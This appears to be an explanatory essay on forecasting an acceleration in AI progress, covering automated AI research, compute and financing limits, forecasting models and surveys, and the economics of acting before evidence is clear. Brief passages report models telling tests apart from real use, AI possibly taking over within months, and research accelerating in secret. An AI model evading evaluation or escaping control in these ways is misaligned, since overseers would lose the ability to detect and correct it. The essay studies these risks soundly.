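Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the loop, using points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which gives a return to research of 1. Their regression implies that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those 6.5 points would have to increase research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

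They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If Anthropic's staff were right to report a fourfold uplift in spring 2026, each of those points added about 9% to their productivity. Each point adds less to total research effort, about 5% with Greenblatt's exponent, because labour is only part of that effort.

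This is fairly weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

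An average over 16 points also hides the trend, and the authors think the effect per point is rising. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold uplift by November, three times the spring figure. If the index rose at its usual 14 points a year over those months, each point added about 12% to the uplift, or between 6% and 7% after allowing for labour's share. The loop therefore seems to be getting stronger, but even these generous self-reports do not put it past the 15% mark.

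### Chips, power and money

All these calculations become less favourable if compute stops growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's AI chip capacity is currently growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Most of that capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, so for a few years they can increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share. After that, their growth depends on how many chips the world makes.

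That total will be hard to keep multiplying. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in three years, about a quarter of what the United States produces annually. Better chips reduce the cost of each calculation, so compute can grow faster than spending, but not 3.3-fold a year for long without a much larger economy. Kwa assumes that this growth slows to twofold a year in 2030 and keeps slowing after that.

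Slower growth in compute could considerably slow gains in AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models software progress as dependent on compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In its forecast, a slowdown delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. These dates already look late, because METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would put that ability in 2027. Growth in the time horizon could still slow in proportion to growth in compute, unless automated research makes software progress less dependent on compute.

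Building data centres takes longer as they get bigger. Epoch AI expects this to slow the growth of compute, partly because investors will want to see what each generation earns before they pay for a much larger one. A company that wants ten times as much compute from chips of the same efficiency also needs ten times as much power, and new power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

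Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that it caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That is about one month of capital spending at the current rate, so opposition has not yet limited total compute much. Developers can also move some projects elsewhere. Opposition would matter more if it blocked projects in many of the places with spare electricity.

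Up to the summer of 2026, money was not Anthropic's main constraint. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company was struggling to get enough compute because it had planned for much slower growth. It turned to its rival Elon Musk for more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading laboratories were planning projects far beyond what their profits could pay for.

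That conclusion depends on investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. Epoch AI describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the compute to improve AI further. If revenue growth disappointed investors, they would invest less, which would slow both the growth of compute and AI progress. This limit could appear more suddenly than the others, although chips and buildings already on order would probably keep compute growing for another year or so.

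A shortage of chips for experiments could slow individual companies as early as 2027. Delays to power and construction would probably show up over the following two or three years. The limit on total spending is the most likely cause of a downward bend across the whole field, around 2029 or 2030, because no company could escape it by outbidding the others. AI might postpone that limit by making the wider economy grow much faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in its model, where higher output funds more research. In the paper's simple simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other sectors.

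## How forecasters put probabilities on a bend

Forecasters estimate the chance of a sharp bend by extending a trend until it reaches some threshold, simulating the research process, or asking people who know the field or have forecast well before. Most then adjust the result by judgment. Nobody can calculate the chance from first principles, because nobody has good measurements of the quantities that matter most, such as how quickly improvements get harder to find. The simulations use guesses for these quantities.

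### Extending a trend

A trend forecast needs a measure, a rule for how it grows and a value at which something important happens. One of the simplest, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies. The nonprofit put that revenue at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this result only some weight because every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and because nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

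By August 2026 it preferred to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the automated coder, the milestone at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and assume that the remainder doubles every $d$ months. If uplift is $U$ today and the milestone requires $U^{*}$, the wait is

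$$\text{months} = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using values the three forecasters mention.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
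| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |

The method can't distinguish 2027 from 2030 without better measurements of current uplift. But its endpoint is easier to guess than the one needed for extrapolating time horizons. Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need before a company could do without its engineers, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

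The AI Futures Project also offers a rule of thumb for extrapolating trends, which is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. The time-horizon trend goes back to 2019, so extending it a few years is reasonable. The staff surveys behind the 3.5-month doubling time cover only seven months, but the forecast needs the trend to hold for two or three times as long.

### Simulating the research process

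In simulations, forecasters try to model what drives the trend, so that the forecast can bend when the causes change. Early simulations estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra's 2020 report used this method and gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which describes even 2043 as a little late now. Much of the error arose because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With newer figures, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

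The most detailed current simulation is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It has three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the pace for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.
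2. **Automating research judgment.** AI now writes all the code, so progress depends on experiment compute and on how well AI chooses and interprets experiments. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose judgment matches that of the best human researcher and who makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI does all the research. The simulation continues through AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, then to superintelligence. Some runs get from the second stage to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more compute.

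Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the forecasters give each setting a range, run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and count how often each outcome occurs. They then correct for whatever they think the model leaves out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. In August Brendan Halstead thought his version was too confident and cut its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

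The medians moved steadily earlier over the following months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the first of the two shifts in the table.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

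The August medians are only about two years apart, but the two forecasters differ much more on how late the automated coder could arrive. Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, and Lifland saw the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Until August, the forecasters had also not settled whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

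### How much the settings matter

Thomas Kwa, in his February note for METR, objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If the milestone is ten doublings away and the first takes six months, the wait is five years if every doubling takes the same time, a little over three years if each takes 10% less time than the last, and eight years if each takes 10% more. A few years of noisy data cannot distinguish these cases. Kokotajlo found the same weakness in his own version. Replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, though using recent models' faster doubling time brought it back to 2030.

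The August update partly answers this criticism by giving time horizons less weight. It adds two methods, based on coding uplift and on the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods.

Kwa's model has only eight parameters and leaves out accelerating time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032, and Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. In his model, later dates require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. He also points out that nobody can properly test such models against the past, because AI did so little research before 2025.

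Forecasts of what happens after full automation depend most on how quickly AI's research judgment improves. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 38% of the simulations produced an explosion driven by judgment alone, meaning that each doubling of AI's effect on research would come faster than the last even without more compute or better coding. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

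Jaffe and Sherburn tried replacing the guess about judgment with their TasteVal result. On that test, the best models' efficiency in using experiment compute has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index since December 2025. Kokotajlo's August settings imply a doubling about every 8 points. The substitution raised the chance of an explosion driven by judgment alone from 51% to 88%, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

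The calculation depends heavily on which part of the TasteVal record one extends. Before the break in December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, about half as fast as Kokotajlo had assumed, so extending the earlier trend would have lowered the 51%. The break may partly reflect how the measure behaves near the experts' level. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at designing experiments, and that results from a single chip apply to a large AI company's experiments. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Lifland had already seen preliminary results from the project in August, and raised his estimate of how fast judgment improves only from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale.

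Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar substitution in the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which the self-improvement loop had been too weak to sustain itself. Better judgment makes each unit of experiment compute worth about 15% more per point on the index. With this effect added, the loop sustains itself across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

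### The November revision

METR's estimate that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace greatly surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. 80% of a doubling is about 1.7 times on a logarithmic scale and 1.8 on an ordinary one. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

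They responded by discarding every simulation that did not match the 1.7 and looking at what the remaining ones predicted. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's effect then had to have grown more slowly than in most of the surviving runs. They compared this with simpler methods:

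| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Overall, the group judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work would arrive before 2028.

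Discarding the runs that don't fit is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound, but a model that assigned so low a probability to what happened may have the wrong structure, and the few surviving runs may match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss and reached no strong conclusion. Filtering this way also depends on METR's figure being right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, and a forecaster who filtered for that figure would keep very different runs.

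### Asking experts and practised forecasters

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in large forecasting competitions, usually on politics and world events. The main question was about effective compute, which combines training compute and better algorithms. Respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, it would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean progress at least three times as fast.

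The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely source of such a speed-up and that a surge in physical computing power was unlikely. The question is still open. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, but that would not be enough even if it continued for two years.

METR also asked how hypothetical test results would change these answers. Asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. That removed most of the gap between the two groups, but both still thought a threefold speed-up unlikely. Assuming that AI beat people on day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many respondents already expected this to happen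 by 2027.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5% and the median expert more than 18%. They still disagreed when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. METR calls the results only suggestive because the samples were tiny and answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

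A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), covered a broader milestone: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the choice of respondents. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether people had to give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

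### Which disagreements are real

Many of the best-known forecasts look further apart than they are, because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experts and superforecasters | 2025 | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% and 8% |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | Median late 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Medians 2050 and 2047 |
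| Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 | At least 60% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 | 35% to 65% |

A forecaster could hold several of these views at once. Someone might expect automated research in 2028 and still doubt that progress will triple before 2029, because too little time would remain for two years at the new pace. Kwa made his forecast before most of the year's rapid progress, and both surveys predate METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, an assumption that METR's survey question did not include.

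Some forecasters also have information that others don't. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing towards earlier dates, and in August he used an unpublished estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI was making AI researchers 1.7 times as productive. Outsiders cannot weigh such evidence, but they can ask whether forecasters with access to it have been more accurate.

These differences don't fully explain why the forecasts disagree. The last row of the table and the June survey describe similar abilities, and being as good as top experts is, if anything, the higher standard. Yet one forecast gives roughly even odds before 2028, while the survey medians are around 2050. Tadepalli (2026) identifies a likely reason in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else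 as one more research milestone. People who expect much later dates often think this step requires data from other fields, which AI can't collect quickly. METR's assessment measured only the automation of AI research, so it should not change the mind of anyone whose main doubt is about what comes afterwards.

Forecasters also disagree about whether fully automated research would keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. AI could automate its own research very soon without each gain in capability making the next one faster.

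### Counting evidence once

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance of a bend means odds of 1 to 4, since there are four chances of no bend for every chance of one. The rule multiplies those odds by how much likelier the evidence is if there is a bend:

$$\frac{P(\text{bend} \mid E)}{P(\text{no bend} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{bend})}{P(\text{no bend})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{bend})}{P(E \mid \text{no bend})}.$$

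Suppose a company's internal index would show a clear speed-up 60% of the time if there were a bend and 20% of the time if there weren't. Seeing a speed-up would then triple the odds of a bend. A forecaster who started at odds of 1:4, a probability of 20%, would move to 3:4, a probability of $3/7$, or about 43%.

Suppose a second index also shows a speed-up and would, by itself, be equally strong evidence. Multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. This is correct only if the two indexes' errors are independent. If they share most of their models and benchmarks, an error in one would probably appear in the other. Given the first result, the second might then have a 90% chance of showing a speed-up if there is a bend and a 75% chance if there isn't. That result is only 1.2 times as likely with a bend as without one, so the probability of a bend rises from 43% to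 47%.

Forecasters can use evidence against a bend in the same way. METR found no break in early 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If that result is 1.5 times as likely without a bend as with one, the probability of a bend falls from 47% to 38%. All of these likelihoods are invented, and forecasters can reasonably choose others, but to do the calculation they have to state how much two measurements overlap.

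The AI Futures Project may have made this mistake on a small scale. In August, its three methods for predicting when the automated coder will arrive gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he already had a view about the answer when he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. The methods' agreement in November is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on Anthropic's records, the opinions of its staff and METR's assessment of the company.

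Forecasters who change their minds after reading the same report also don't provide separate evidence for what it says, though their judgment of how strong it is may be useful. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected many of the reactions to METR's report. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.

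Tadepalli suspects that people have been too quick to accept evidence for acceleration and too slow to accept evidence against it. One neglected piece of evidence against it is Google DeepMind's return to the front of the field with new Gemini models, which is surprising if better internal AI was giving OpenAI and Anthropic a growing lead. Another is OpenAI's survey of its researchers, in which the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3. By the same method, an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best models.

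The 1.3 measures the gain from about a year of newer models, because the comparison is with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and was already useful. The uplift compared with having no AI must be larger. But asking people what they would give up is a good way to check their claims about speed, and it produces much lower numbers than asking how many times faster they work.

### How the forecasts have done

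On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year's end, so her forecast already allowed for some acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

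METR's original tasks cannot measure such a horizon. But if the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would reach 80 to 100 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's second forecast and far above her first. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. That had not happened by early December, as should be the case for nine in ten events given a 10% chance.

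Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026 was also too low. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18.

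This is a good reason to give superforecasters' low probabilities less weight than their record in politics would suggest, but it is weaker evidence about who will be right next. A single period of unusually fast progress makes every cautious forecaster wrong at once and makes anyone who always guesses high look accurate. Some predictions by AI company leaders are also too vague to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what the company meant before arguing that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

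Among the optimistic forecasters, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have the best-documented record. Their *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%.

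The averages hide large differences. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in the original grading, AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the total considerably. Someone replied there that company revenue has since overtaken the scenario's figure. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That quantity went from far behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months, so either AI research changed extraordinarily fast or at least one of the measurements was poor.

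The group's modelling has a similarly awkward history. With median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted that a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder, would arrive between January 2027 and September 2028. The group later found that the model ignored diminishing returns to software research, left out experiment compute and contained a bug. Fixing these problems and updating the group's estimates moved the date to December 2031. Less than a year later, the group expected an even harder milestone in 2027. The corrections still improved the model, because a model that gets one date right only because its errors cancel out is unreliable for other forecasts.

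Greenblatt's record shows why forecasts of AI progress are hard to score. In 2025 he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, his forecast was much too low. If the uplift is closer to what Tadepalli infers from OpenAI's researchers, AI has made overall progress only a little more than 1.1 times as fast, and his forecast was about right or slightly high.

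## Whether to act before the evidence is clear

Governments and companies have to decide what to do while forecasters still disagree. A new law, a trained team of inspectors or better defences for hospital computers can take a year or more to put in place, and good evidence of a bend may take even longer to arrive. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later, although Anthropic's own charts had already shown possible signs of a change in April.

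### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make some harms impossible to prevent. But acting early can entrench measures that don't work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 report describes it as plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and it recommends no particular policy.

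Waiting also doesn't guarantee clear evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

How much proof governments demand before acting is itself a policy choice. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a very high standard leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s also called for more evidence to delay regulation. These examples are a little one-sided because both products turned out to be very harmful, and a fair test would include scares that came to nothing. But Casper and colleagues draw a modest conclusion, that the first AI regulations should help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to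 do it.

### When waiting pays

Economists have studied a similar choice in business investment. Suppose a factory costs 10 to build and will be worth either 16 or 6, with equal probability. Building it now brings an expected profit of 1. If the company waits to learn the value, it will build only if the factory is worth 16, which raises the expected profit to 3 as long as the delay itself costs little. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, explains that a company should therefore generally want more than a small expected profit before it makes an investment it can't undo.

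Unlike a company that can postpone building a factory, a government that waits a year may not have the same choice later, because AI companies keep developing their models in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cautions that a decision counts as an option only if the right to act later is credible and the possible loss is limited. A sharp bend in AI progress could mean that neither condition holds.

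Climate policy is therefore a closer comparison than a factory. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simplified model in which waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could pass a tipping point quickly. AI policy resembles the first case if progress stays steady and the second if it bends sharply. METR needed more than a year of data to estimate one doubling of Anthropic's pace, while in Cotra's extrapolation the next two doublings would take nine months in total.

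People also learn some things about AI only by building and using it, so halting everything would stop much of the learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both ways of learning. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but may spread something dangerous that nobody can recall, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts over time. In the model, no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. To enforce such a cap, a regulator would need to know how capable a company's unreleased models are.

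### A worked example

Suppose a measure takes 12 months to put in place, and the probability of a bend within that time is 20%. If no bend comes, having acted costs 1. If a bend comes and the government has not acted, the cost is 10. The expected costs are

$$\text{act now: } 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.2 \times 10 = 2.0.$$

Acting now has a much lower expected loss, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. The two choices have equal expected losses when the probability $p$ that action is needed satisfies $1-p = 10p$, so $p = 1/11$, or about 9%.

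If half of all bends come with a warning early enough for the government to act, the expected loss from waiting falls to 1.0 and the break-even probability rises to 17%. At a 20% probability of a bend, acting now still has a slightly lower expected loss. Waiting would become the better choice only if warnings came in time for more than 60% of bends.

These sums count the price of the measure only when it proves unnecessary. They also assume that the harm from a bend comes late enough for a measure begun today to be ready. A more general version lets $c$ be the cost of needless action, $L$ the cost of late action, $w$ the chance of a timely warning and $e$ the chance that the measure works. The break-even probability is then

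$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{c + e(1-w)L}.$$

| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original example, with no warning | 9% |
| Timely warning in half of cases | 17% |
| The same warning, and the measure works only half the time | 29% |
| The same warning, and needless action costs 5 | 50% |
| The same warning, and needless action costs 0.1 | 2% |
| The same warning, and late action costs 100 | 2% |

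The arguments over when to act are mostly about these inputs. Forecasters disagree about $p$, but their disagreement affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the medians from METR's 2025 survey, 8% for superforecasters and 20% for experts, were estimates of $p$ in this example, the superforecasters would wait and the experts would act, with or without the warning. Forecasters with estimates of 20% and 60% would both act.

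People who fear that AI could escape human control set $L$ very high. People who worry about governments gaining too much power over technology set $c$ high for any measure that restricts what companies may build or publish. The last two inputs, $w$ and $e$, get less attention, but they can matter as much as the probability.

### The case for preparing early

The fullest case for early preparation comes from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was. But *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that one is possible and that this justifies preparing now. The participants included Kapoor, who doubts that a sharp bend is near.

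The workshop favoured preparing mainly because evidence might not settle the dispute in time. People who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away results that don't fit their view. If a model uses a mouse and keyboard badly, a sceptic may blame a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist may blame poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were the easy ones to check.

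Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. Clear evidence about the top levels might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. TasteVal and similar tests have since covered part of the third, but there is still little evidence on strategy.

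Other signs tend to come late. Companies might stop hiring junior engineers only well after AI had taken over their work, and outsiders can't easily see a growing gap between internal and public models. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future where research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until AI systems begin operating outside the company. In that future, $w$ in the worked example would be close to zero.

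Their proposals are mostly ways of raising $w$ and shortening the 12 months:

- Companies could report on research automation in two tiers, with sensitive details going to the government and a general account to the public.
- New laws could protect whistleblowers who reveal dangerous activity that is legal. Most existing protections cover only illegal conduct.
- Governments could write emergency plans for a rapid improvement in AI.

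Reporting rules for AI companies can backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies already share information informally, and a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what they share. A fixed list of required figures could also go out of date. The workshop produced no strong recommendations.

Preparation is a middle course, much like the pilot projects that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* discusses, in which a company spends a little to learn before making a large commitment. Suppose that plans, trained staff and reporting rules cost 0.1, and that they raise the chance of acting on a warning in time from 50% to 80%. With a 20% chance of a bend, the expected cost is

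$$0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 0.5.$$

Preparing beats both acting now, at 0.8, and simply waiting, at 1.0. With these invented figures, it is the best choice whenever the probability of a bend is between about 3% and 30%. A government can therefore have good reason to prepare even if it considers a bend unlikely, provided it would act when the warning came.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that nobody can reliably estimate a policy's effects, and that for some policies nobody knows whether they would help or harm.

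The point about policies is the stronger objection. A government doesn't need a precise estimate to decide, because it only has to judge whether the probability of a bend is above or below the break-even point. But if a measure makes the danger worse, $e$ is negative, and no probability can justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, could reduce one risk while increasing others. Having only a few developers would make it easier to watch for a superintelligence. It would also concentrate power, leave safety research to a few companies' staff, and expose many products to the same flaw in a shared model. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, would reduce those problems but make a dangerous system harder to contain. Compromise between these policies doesn't help much, so they favour measures that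 remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

They call this approach resilience. It means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by the same two authors, gives examples. Governments could pay people to find security flaws in public systems, help schools and hospitals test their defences with AI, and require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would protect people from biological attacks whether or not the attackers had used AI.

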